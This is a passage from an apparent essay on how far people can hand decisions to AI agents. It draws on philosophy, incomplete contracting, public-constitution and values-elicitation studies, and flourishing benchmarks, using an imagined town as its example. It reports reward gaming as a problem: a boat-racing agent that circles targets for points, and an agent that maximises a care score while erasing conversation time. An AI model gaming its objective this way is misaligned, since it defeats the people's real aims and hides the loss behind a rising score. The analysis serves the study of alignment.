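Some of these arguments apply to a person's own life, some to collective rule, and some to both. Dworkin's endorsement requirement and Raz's exception for matters that one should decide oneself both support a person's say over her own life. Neither does much to support collective rule, since the nurse's approval of her own evenings doesn't settle who should run the hospital. Estlund offers his argument as an account of political authority. It rules out governing a town by people whom reasonable residents could doubt, but it would not by itself stop a legitimate council from interfering in the widower's friendships. Pettit's argument covers both, because unchecked power is domination whether it is over a flat or a town. Ball's premise about standing also covers both, while his premise about inheritance is mainly about who runs civilisation as a whole.

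A person can satisfy most of these requirements and still hand over nearly everything to an agent. The widower meets Dworkin's requirement if he sincerely believes that a life planned by his agent is the best life for him. Estlund says that a doctor's authority comes mainly from consent, and an agent could acquire authority over a willing user the same way. Laukkonen and colleagues would call this arrangement consented guidance. If the choice is informed and free, the endorsement and legitimacy arguments give nobody else a reason to forbid it.

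Pettit's argument limits what people may delegate. Republican thinkers have long held that a man who sells himself into slavery is still a slave, because his consent on one day gives him no control on the next. The widower may therefore let the agent run his life as long as he can take the job back, and a town may do the same by a vote it can later reverse. Raz's exception sets a different kind of limit, because if some decisions are worth making oneself, a person who gives them all away loses something even if she could reclaim them. That loss is a reason for her to hesitate, but it doesn't justify anyone else stopping her.

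Ball worries that a society could reach a future nobody wanted through individually sensible decisions to delegate. People who consent to an agent doing one task have not consented to the world that results when everyone does the same, and the town's residents never voted on that world.

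## Can people set the ends and leave the means to machines?

If residents delegate one task at a time, they may end up with a town that none of them chose. An obvious remedy is for people to set the ends, by choosing what kind of town they want, and delegate only the means to agents.

Before today's AI agents existed, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed that citizens define society's aims while legislators devise the means, as Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) explains. He thinks ordinary citizens are competent to choose aims but would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to choose means. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) counts his proposal among attempts to reconcile equality between citizens with the fact that some people know more than others.

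In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson goes further and proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, while betting markets estimate which policies would raise it. Suppose the town adopted the scheme with a welfare score out of 100. Traders would bet on next year's score if the hospital opens all night, and separately on the score if it doesn't. If the prices implied a score of 64 with night opening and 61 without, the town would open the hospital at night and call off the bets on the option it rejected. To support the proposal, Hanson cites evidence that such markets forecast well. For example, they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

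Companies describe their plans for agents in similar terms. Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) describes people doing less step-by-step work and spending more time setting direction, defining standards and evaluating outcomes. In the last of the three phases Microsoft foresees, agents run entire business processes and check in with people as needed.

There is a good case for letting people set the ends and leaving the means to agents. Agents may well forecast better than residents, but nobody has shown that they can judge what is worth having. However, this division works only if people can say what they want before they see what getting it would involve.

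### A neighbourhood good for children

Suppose the residents of the streets around the school vote for "a neighbourhood good for children" and ask the agents to bring it about. Nobody votes against it. The agents come up with three plans, for which we can invent some figures:

| Plan | Traffic speed | Monthly rent | Unsupervised play per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railings along the pavements and a staffed playground | 30 mph | £900 | 1 hour a week |
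| Streets closed to through traffic | 10 mph | £1,050 | 8 hours a week |
| New flats on the waste ground | 20 mph | £750 | 2 hours a week |

The railings keep children away from the cars, but the children rarely go out without an adult. Closing the streets to through traffic lets a nine-year-old call for her friends and stay out until tea. It also makes the area so pleasant that rents rise and some families have to leave. The flats let those families stay but take up the ground where the older children build dens.

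All three plans are good for children in some sense. "Good for children" means safe if the agents put up the railings, free to roam if they close the streets, and able to stay if they build the flats. An agent that picks one plan has decided what the residents voted for, even if it meant only to carry out their wishes.

The agents could ask people in advance how they weigh play against rent. The flats offer more play than the railings for less money, so on those two measures the choice is between the flats and the closed streets. The closed streets give each child six more hours of play a week than the flats and cost £300 more a month, or £50 a month for each extra weekly hour. A mother who says she would pay £60 would therefore get the closed streets. But then she learns that her daughter's two best friends belong to families who can't afford £1,050 a month. The extra hours are worth much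 less to her daughter if those friends move away. The mother answered honestly about hours and rent, but the agents didn't ask her about who would still be living there.

She might then ask for a plan that wasn't on the list, such as closing only the two streets nearest the school and building the flats on a car park. By this point she wants the children who already live there to be able to go out on their own, which is more specific than what she voted for.

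The American philosopher John Dewey thought this was how people normally arrive at their ends. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and elsewhere, he argued that people have no complete idea of an end until they know what it takes to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a walker on her way to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a bear on the far side looks hungry. These obstacles make getting to the lake less attractive to her.

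The weight people give a quality can change in the same way. A man who usually prefers cheap, durable suits to stylish ones needs a suit for job interviews. He may decide that style matters more, or that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit only once. Dewey thought people can't tell how much weight a quality deserves until they see it combined with others in the options before them.

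A critic could reply that the walker never stopped liking lakes and had wanted to avoid injury all along, so she changed her plan and not her ends. Dewey accepted that deliberation always takes some values for granted, although people may question them on another occasion. But even if every resident's deepest values stay fixed, the town still has a problem, because the agents have to act on an instruction that didn't rank play against rent. Hanson's representatives would face the same difficulty when they decided how much leisure or health should count in the welfare score, though they could revise it later.

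### Why instructions have gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied this problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares giving an AI system a goal with hiring a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every circumstance, and working out and writing down even the foreseeable ones is expensive. Courts also can't verify everything that matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately and expect to renegotiate when they know more.

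Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards designers give to AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, so mistakes in them are routine and largely unavoidable. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

The gaps do more harm when some goals are easier to measure than others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. In the town, a roadside sensor can measure traffic speed, and the leases record the rents. Unsupervised play is harder to count because once an adult comes to watch, it is more or less supervised. Agents with a strong incentive to reduce accidents and none to protect play would probably choose the railings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield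 suggest that it is sometimes better to weaken or even remove the reward for an easily measured goal.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they don't take them literally. A worker who is paid for every box she carries will walk round a vase in her path, even though her contract doesn't mention it. She knows that if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her good name, and she would feel bad. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems need a similar ability to consult laws and customs. Building in one community's norms wouldn't be enough, because what people want varies with the circumstances, and nobody would mind about the vase if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

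A present-day AI model would probably avoid the vase, because it has learned from what people write and almost everyone agrees that vases shouldn't be broken. But the residents haven't yet decided how much play is worth in rent, so even an agent with excellent common sense can't look up the answer.

Someone therefore has to decide what happens when the instructions don't cover a case. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to put one's choice into practice. Residents who vote on the ends keep formal authority, but if only the agents know what each plan would do to the street, they have most of the real authority.

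### Goods that consist in taking part

Suppose the parents on one street close it to traffic themselves so their children can play. They borrow cones, take turns standing at the corner and argue about parking, and by the end of the summer they know each other's names. The agents could have closed the street by Monday and given the children just as much time to play, but the parents would have missed getting to know each other through the work. Part of the value of raising a child, running a club or governing a town lies in doing it, and much of that work is coordination.

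In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lauri Pietinalho, Jukka Luoma and Matt Statler make a similar argument about economic life. They draw on the economist Edmund Phelps, who holds that people flourish in a dynamic economy by exploring and creating as well as by enjoying the results. This includes workers who try new methods and customers who take a chance on new products. Pietinalho, Luoma and Statler fear that entrepreneurs will end up like today's delivery drivers, following instructions from an algorithm whose workings they can't see.

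They also claim that AI can't produce anything truly new. Relying on that is risky because the next system may prove it wrong, and their argument about flourishing doesn't depend on it. Someone who wanted to open a café would miss out on working it out for herself if she left the planning to a machine, even if the machine had all the best ideas.

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, is much happier to see work disappear. He thinks work is bad for most people most of the time, and that we should speed up its automation. He worries instead about the automation of the rest of life. It can block achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention and manipulate them. It can also turn them into "moral patients", who receive well-being but change nothing themselves.

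Danaher considers whether people should merge with machines to stay relevant. He rejects this, partly because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still demand a life of work, according to the Dublin Review of Books. He prefers a "virtual utopia" of games and simulated worlds. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* reports that he expects this utopia to preserve human agency, different ways to live and a meaningful connection to the real world.

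In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines the extreme case of this problem, a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Even exercise and study would be unnecessary, because tiny machines could train people's bodies while they slept and AI could add knowledge directly to their brains (see Hammerton's 2024 review of the book).

Bostrom thinks people could still have good lives. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges his suggestions by how much a person demands. Someone who only wants to avoid empty pleasure could appreciate art or enjoy her tea. Someone who wants a real chance of failing could climb Everest. Climbers don't think the climb is pointless, even though a helicopter can already take people to the summit. Someone who insists on doing what no machine could do for her might keep a religious fast, or honour a grandmother who hoped her descendants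 would remember her.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires producing value, which people in the world Bostrom imagines could no longer do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom doesn't defend his theory systematically against its rivals or show how to weigh the lost meaning against the pleasure and beauty of that world.

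Danaher and Bostrom give good reasons to think that people could live well without being useful, but it doesn't follow that they could live well without deciding anything. Climbing is still worthwhile when a helicopter could reach the summit, because climbers accept rules against using one. But if agents set a town's budget regardless of how its councillors voted, the councillors could only debate it. Astral Codex Ten suggests politics as a source of meaning that Bostrom barely discusses. People in his utopia would still have to decide, for example, whether to allow zones where no machine would rescue a fallen climber. Politics can give people meaning in this way only if their votes affect what happens.

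Not everyone wants to take part in everything. The nurse may be happy never to attend another rota meeting, and the hospital shouldn't keep a bad rota just because fixing it brings the staff together.

### Delegating a step at a time

People already delegate means before settling their ends, and they revise those ends when they learn what the means involve. A patient tells a surgeon that she wants to walk without pain, hears that surgery would keep her from her allotment for six months, and decides to live with the pain. Voters ask officials to reduce traffic, see which streets it moves to, and vote differently next time.

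Dewey's view supports delegating to machines when people then reconsider what they asked for. He treated a judgement about what is good as a hypothesis that people test by acting on it and seeing whether they value the result. His argument therefore counts against giving an instruction once and never revisiting it.

To reconsider their request, residents need to see the options in terms they care about. Parents can weigh a plan if they are told that sixty families would have to leave, but not if they are only given a child-friendliness score of 0.83. The agents also make most of the decision themselves if they compare 4,000 plans and show residents only three. Residents could ask for the best plan under each of several interpretations of their request, which would at least show them that it can be read in more than one way.

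The agents also have to recognise when a question is about ends. Microsoft describes a pattern in which many agents work in parallel and refer exceptions to a person. But an agent could easily treat the railings as a detail of road engineering and never refer the decision to a person.

It also helps to take reversible steps first. The town could use planters to close the streets for one summer, then remove the planters in an afternoon if residents disliked the result. It couldn't easily bring back families who had left, or recover the waste ground once flats were built on it. But good coordination can make even a small step hard to reverse. If one agent reroutes the buses round the closed streets, and another changes the school's hours to fit the buses, reopening the streets would disrupt people's mornings.

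Residents also need time to object. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes two proposals by Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school. An "agent charter" would specify what an agent may decide alone and what it must refer to people. "Reflective escrow" would hold each proposed decision and the reasoning behind it before the agent acted. Schrage's framework is theoretical so far.

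John Horton and Peyman Shahidi, also at MIT, found that grouping tasks together and having people contribute at the start and the end is most efficient. But if Dewey is right, people often work out what they want in the middle, when they see what the means involve. Consulting them then might not slow the work much, since Renee Gosline, another MIT researcher, found that well-placed friction improves outcomes with little loss of efficiency. The right delay depends on the decision, since residents can take a month to decide about the waste ground but an ambulance can't wait for a consultation.

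### What to delegate and what to keep

The following decisions run roughly from those that people can delegate whole to those that lose their point if someone else makes them:

1. *Repairing boilers and timing traffic lights.* People agree on what counts as success and soon notice if they don't get it.
2. *Drawing up the hospital rota.* An agent can do this within limits that the nurses set, provided that a nurse can refuse a shift.
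3. *Choosing a treatment or a flat.* An agent can forecast and recommend, but the person needs to see the options because she may not know what she wants until she does.
4. *Planning a neighbourhood.* Agents can draw up plans and run trials. Residents need to choose between them at each stage, because they have to settle whose interests come first as well as what they want.
5. *Deciding what agents measure, which options they show and what they refer back.* Residents can take advice on this, but if they leave it to the agents, the agents determine how much the residents get to decide.
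6. *Running a club or governing a town.* An agent can keep the minutes and forecast the budget. The members stop governing themselves once their decisions make no difference.
7. *Raising a child, being a friend or keeping a promise.* An agent could hire a gardener for the widower, and the roses would probably do better. But he promised his wife that he would keep up her garden, and paying someone else to do it isn't quite what he promised.

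## How can people's views of the good life be put into a form that agents use?

An agent will leave the garden to the widower only if its records show why the garden matters to him. He could tell a neighbour about the promise in a minute, and the neighbour would know what to do when his knees got worse. An agent has to apply what he says to thousands of decisions, few of which he will have foreseen. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value. How much of the promise it preserves depends largely on the form in which the agent stores his answer.

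### Three records of one garden

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares three forms. A list of preferences records which options a person would choose over others. Economists design markets around such lists, and AI developers collect them by asking people which of two answers is better, then train models on them. Plain text is used for company mission statements and AI "constitutions", which are lists of principles for a model. A thick model of value records what a person prefers, and also what her values are about and why she holds them.

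Suppose the agent keeps only the widower's preferences, as shown by his gardening on forty of the last fifty dry afternoons and twice turning down a gardener. It can predict that he will turn down a third gardener, but it can't tell whether he is keeping a promise, saving money or avoiding strangers. Edelman and colleagues think this is the basic weakness of preferences, because choices driven by impulse, addiction or social pressure look the same as choices driven by people's deepest commitments. Economists have tried to fix this by leaving out choices made when people are addicted or badly informed. But someone then has to decide what counts as addiction or enough information, and the list of preferences doesn't help with that.

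If the agent instead keeps a sentence, "I want to keep up my garden," it could reasonably hire a gardener. A fuller sentence that mentioned the promise would be much better, and current models would understand it. Edelman and colleagues still think text is an unreliable guide. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model whose constitution requires it to be helpful could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas behind them. Each is helpful in some sense, and the text doesn't specify which sense applies.

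In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that if a model is told only to be "good" or "wise", nobody can know which values it used, though they concede that it could work out from context what the instruction requires. This objection is stronger than the one about exams because it holds even if models interpret such instructions well.

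In a thick model, the agent would record what the widower pays attention to when he makes decisions about the garden, which might include whether he is doing the work himself and whether his wife would still recognise the place. When his knees fail, the agent could then infer that he may still keep the promise if a neighbour's grandson digs under his direction, but would not if a contractor replants the beds.

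The thick model loses something too. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes and passing fads, so the agent might leave out that he simply likes being outdoors by ten. If a good life consists partly in getting what one wants, this preference is part of his good. They compare their approach to a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves without telling them what to say. But excluding fads and addictions already reflects an opinion about what matters in life, although a mild one that most people would share. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

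### A constitution by public vote

Researchers had already tried to collect people's values as text. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic developed, a model judges possible answers against a list of principles, and its developers train it on those judgements. Anthropic compiled the original list itself. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write another.

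The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, although they screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Each participant voted on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could then add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that couldn't be put into effect through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

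A simple count of votes would have favoured whichever bloc was largest. Software therefore sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement s by multiplying the proportions of the groups that agreed with it:

consensus(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 99% of A and 70% of B accept has about 89% support overall, but it scores only 0.69. One that 90% of A and 85% of B accept has slightly less support overall, about 88%, but scores 0.77. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so they would have kept only the second of these two statements.

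The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories.

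On questions from opinion surveys, the public's model also gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. That makes sense if people wanted an impartial assistant rather than one that shared their views, and it shows why copying people's opinions is a poor way to follow their wishes.

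However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such models follow individual principles. The constitution also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. In the town, these conflicts cause most of the difficulty, since nearly everyone would vote for safe streets, free play and low rents.

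*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants choose govern everyone. Multiplying across groups reduces this problem only for people who vote alike in large enough numbers for the software to give them their own group. With two groups for the whole United States, a small religious community would have had little protection.

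### A map of wiser values

Klingefjord and colleagues thought that people who voted for the same statement might not agree about much. The statements in the public exercise included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", and two people could support the latter while disagreeing about nearly every case. Their own method, Moral Graph Elicitation, is an early attempt at a thick model. They tried it with 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation:

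1. The participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do. The others came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework and from someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked the participant what an AI system should consider when answering. If the participant gave a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it, or asked about a time when the participant had lived by it.
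3. The chatbot wrote a "values card", which listed what the participant paid attention to in such choices. It was meant to leave out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. The participant could edit the card until satisfied with it.
4. The participant read three stories, also by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser.
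5. When most of those asked about a pair of values agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, for that kind of situation only.

The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants typically took 15 minutes. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that counts indirect support as well as direct votes. If one person thinks honesty with tact is wiser than plain honesty, and another thinks a fuller respect for the listener is wiser than honesty with tact, both judgements count in favour of respect.

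This can bring out experience that a vote would hide. In 60 of the conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants most often expressed a value that the researchers called "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly on a plain count of votes. The town could use this, since few residents know what it is like to grow old alone. But this result covers only one value on one question, and the most common view among people with experience isn't necessarily the wisest.

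Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. After seeing which neighbouring values others thought wiser or less wise, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. Those who had started with slogans felt as well represented as anyone else. The researchers also ran two exercises like that of Huang and colleagues, on similar samples, and found that participants rated Klingefjord and colleagues' method higher on every relevant question.

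The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote each one to make a change in a person look like a gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A town could test this by showing half the participants a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction. If most of them still saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

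The interview may also change the question. According to Edelman and colleagues, some participants wanted the chatbot to tell the girl "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they were paying attention to things like whether she had a chance to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Someone who thinks abortion is a grave wrong could sincerely accept that card. But the girl could talk to her mentors and still have the abortion, so the record would omit what that person cared about most. Klingefjord and colleagues could fairly answer that they asked how a chatbot should respond, not what the girl should do. Even so, the agreement in the graph is partly agreement to discuss something less divisive. An interviewer could similarly dismiss a resident's judgement that the old market should stay open as a slogan, and so leave it out of the record.

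The 2024 study did not train a model. A year later, Edelman and colleagues still used it as their main worked example, and they listed as an open question whether such methods could work for larger and more diverse populations.

### Drafting common ground, and consulting the public

Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI system to help people agree on a text. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose theory of communication inspired it. Members of small British groups each wrote down an opinion on an issue such as Brexit, immigration or universal childcare. The system drafted a statement for the whole group, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. The researchers had trained the system on people's responses to earlier drafts, aiming to maximise the group's approval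 of its statements.

Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues found that group members' views often moved closer together after this process, but not after they had only shared their opinions with each other.

The system aimed for approval, which vague statements can win more easily than specific ones. Every resident could endorse "the town should value both its children and its heritage", but that would not help anyone decide whether to build on the market. Participants found the statements informative, so the experiments may not have produced many like this. A town would still need to check whether people who approved a statement also agreed on what to do next.

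Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. People who debate and agree on a joint statement, like the parents who close their own street, may learn more about each other than people who each send comments to a machine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that despite much speculation about such tools, researchers have done relatively little to test how well they work.

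In 2025 OpenAI ran a collective alignment survey, which was closer to an ordinary public consultation. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which objections to act on and made some changes.

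The researchers in the other studies made similar decisions. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off and reworded the public's statements as instructions, while Klingefjord and colleagues decided what counted as a value. They were open about these choices, and any such project has to make some. But if residents wrote a constitution for their town's agents and a supplier chose the cut-off, the residents would have less authority than they seemed to.

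### When people go on disagreeing

These methods mostly look for something that people can share. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways one model could serve people whose values remain different. Suppose a resident asks a model how a person should spend old age.

- An **Overton-pluralistic** model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time.
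- A **steerable** model answers from a particular point of view when someone asks it to, such as that of a devout Catholic or of a man who has always lived alone.
- A **distributional** model gives each answer about as often as people in a particular population would. If 70% of the town would recommend company and 30% solitude, 70% of its replies would recommend company.

All three make sense for a model that only talks, but they are harder to apply to an agent that acts. An Overton-pluralistic planning agent could describe every reasonable view about traffic, but it would still have to close the street or leave it open. A distributional agent might close it on 60% of days because 60% of residents wanted it closed, which would satisfy almost nobody. A distributional model would be more useful for forecasting how residents might vote.

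Steerability suits decisions about a person's own life. The widower's agent could follow his idea of a good old age, and the agent of the woman upstairs could follow hers. But steerability doesn't help when their agents have to agree on one set of quiet hours for the building. Someone also has to decide how far people may steer their agents. For example, a father might want an agent to raise his daughter according to a view of women's lives that she will later reject.

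### Who writes the description of a good life?

Laukkonen and colleagues take the steerable idea further and want AI to support flourishing in a "user-authored" way. They compare most present work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which became good at diagnosing illness but could not use those diagnoses to work out what a good life was. A model can likewise pass a long list of safety checks and still flatter people or waste their time. They think developers should also aim at something positive.

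Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that this aim could turn into paternalism. A system could contain hidden assumptions about what is good and push people towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. The danger is greater if designers treat well-being as a single quantity to maximise. They don't conclude from this that an AI system should satisfy every preference. They leave the choice of goals to users and communities, so one person might have an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another might have one that holds her to her long-term plans.

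Choosing a setting gives a person less control than writing out his own values. Suppose the widower selects "support my long-term growth", and the agent takes growth to mean making friends. He has then authorised the agent to pursue a goal he never had in mind. He would have more control over a values card, because he could read it, cross out a line or withdraw it entirely.

But the widower might not have written the card himself. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people describe their values in long conversations with an AI system, it is hard to tell what they would have said on their own from what they accepted at the system's suggestion. They raise this as an objection to storing values as text, but it also applies to an interview that ends in a values card. The interviewer could at least keep the widower's first answer next to the finished card. If he had said "I promised Margaret"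 and the card read "cultivating continuity through embodied care", he or his neighbour could see what the AI had added.

### Measuring how well lives are going

Agents could measure how people's lives are going and try to improve the results, instead of recording what people value. The most widely used framework, which VanderWeele and Teubner apply to AI, has six domains. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, chose five of them, including happiness and close relationships, because nearly everyone wants them and values them for their own sake. He added financial security because people need it to sustain the others.

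The Global Flourishing Study applies this framework. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as a $43.4 million project that follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. On average across those countries, older people, married people and people who attended religious services more than once a week reported the highest life satisfaction and happiness. These are associations, so they don't show that the widower would be happier if an agent got him to go to church.

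Such surveys rely on people's own answers, so the results reflect their judgement, including its limits. The widower could score well on relationships, even though one would expect him to score badly. The questions ask whether people are content with their friendships and whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would want, and he could honestly say yes to both. Whether his score would be a mistake depends on which theory of well-being is right.

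Hilliard and colleagues turned the framework into a test for AI models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The technology company Gloo directed the work, with researchers from Valkyrie Intelligence and contributors from Biblica, a Bible publisher. The team added a seventh domain, faith and spirituality, drawing on research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a path to flourishing, not a component of it.

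The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Over three-quarters have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing examinations in subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and personal finance. The rest are requests for advice, and other AI models mark the responses while playing the part of experts in each domain. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

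In mid-2025 the researchers tested 28 models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67, and the average was 60. No model reached the researchers' target of 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". Models did best on finance, with an average of 81, and worst on faith, with 35. These models are now old, so we can learn little about present systems from their scores, but how the scores were calculated still matters. Without faith, o3 would have scored about 78, so people who disagree about whether faith belongs in a good life would also disagree about how good the model was.

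A high score also doesn't show that anybody flourished. A model gets one by knowing facts and giving advice that another model rates highly. The scoring gives the minimum to answers that are useless because they defer or don't address the question, as it does to harmful ones. That is reasonable when a model avoids a question about tax. But an adviser who gave the widower a few things to think about and left him to answer his own question about friendship might get no credit for what could be the best answer.

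Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring the effects on people. Their "Return on Flourishing" is modelled on financial return on investment:

RoF = ΔF / C,

where ΔF is the change in flourishing that an AI system or policy brings about and C is what it costs. If the town spent £2 million on agents, and this raised its flourishing score by 3 points, the return would be 1.5 points per million pounds. The score combines physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, with weights that the people affected should help to choose.

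A single total could hide a serious loss, so Ruan and colleagues add conditions. No dimension may fall below an agreed minimum, no group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result must hold up when analysts change the weights and methods. The system must also do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In their hypothetical example, a company uses AI to redesign 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy and find less meaning in their work. The project succeeds on an ordinary business case, but under these conditions the company would have to redesign it with the workers before going further.

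That would improve on counting output alone, but nobody has validated the measure yet, and the example is hypothetical. Surveys are also too slow and expensive for firms that are adopting AI quickly, so Ruan and colleagues want to add indicators that organisations already collect, such as sickness absence. They note that some of these are ambiguous, since people may take more sick leave because they are less healthy or because time off is easier to get.

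Ruan and colleagues also warn that the score isn't ready to serve as an AI system's reward, and that maximising it should never override people's rights. Yet they propose training goals of the form αΠ + βF, where Π is something like profit and F is flourishing, with the weight shifting towards F as AI makes goods abundant. An agent with that goal would have a strong reason to raise whatever measure was used for F.

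### How a score can replace the judgement behind it

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Suppose the carer who visits the nurse's father has ten hours a week for him. The agency's system logs the m hours she spends on meals, washing and medicines, but not the u hours she spends talking to him. If both are good for him, and each extra hour of either does less good than the one before, we can represent the true value of her visits as √m + √u. The agent's score is just m.

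| Logged tasks (m) | Conversation (u) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 hours | 4 hours | 6 | 4.45 |
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 hours | 0 hours | 10 | 3.16 |

If the carer has been spending six hours on tasks and four on conversation, an agent that maximises the score will move her to ten hours of tasks and no conversation. The score rises by two-thirds, while the true value falls by 29%, from 4.45 to 3.16. Losing the last hour of conversation accounts for 0.84 of that fall, more than losing the first three hours combined.

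The table also shows why people come to trust such scores. If the carer had started with two hours of tasks and eight of conversation, moving to five of each would have raised both the score and the true value. Before the score started to do harm, the town would have collected good evidence that it worked.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and an agent's goal mentions only some of them. If the agent keeps optimising, it drives the unmentioned ones down to their lowest possible level. They found that this leaves the person worse off without limit when, roughly, the losses from neglect have no limit and gains in what the agent measures can't make up for them. The father's case is milder because conversation can't fall below zero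 hours and his meals are still worth having. The result wouldn't apply at all if better-organised meals left the carer more time to talk, or if the agent stopped at a reasonable score.

Neither a geometric mean nor a minimum for each dimension would protect the conversation, because both apply only to what someone has measured. The agency could start logging conversation, but the agent might then schedule ten minutes of small talk and neglect whatever made the earlier conversations worth having. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the person does better if she can keep changing the agent's goal as she sees the results, or if the goal takes account of everything the agent might affect. A goal that complete is hard to write when nobody can list everything that matters in a good life. Changing the goal along the way is more practical, but somebody has to notice that the score has gone wrong.

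That becomes harder once people start thinking in terms of the score. Test scores can distort what teachers do, and Edelman and colleagues point out that the scores can also narrow public debate. Voters and parents argue about how to raise the results, and the aim of bringing up creative or well-rounded citizens drops out of the debate without anyone having decided that creativity doesn't matter.

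The same could happen in the town. The nurse tells the agency that her father's carer no longer stays to talk, and the manager replies that his care score has never been higher. Her complaint is a reason to change what the agents measure if the town uses the score as evidence of good care, but she will seem mistaken if the town has come to treat the score as the definition of good care.

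## How could a system of many agents be held to human ends?

Even if the care agency listens to the nurse and rewrites its records to explain to its agent why her father's conversations with his carer matter, and every other agent in the town serves its own principal just as faithfully, the town could still end up with outcomes nobody wanted. This is because instructions lose meaning as agents pass them on, principals want incompatible things, and some outcomes arise only from how agents interact.

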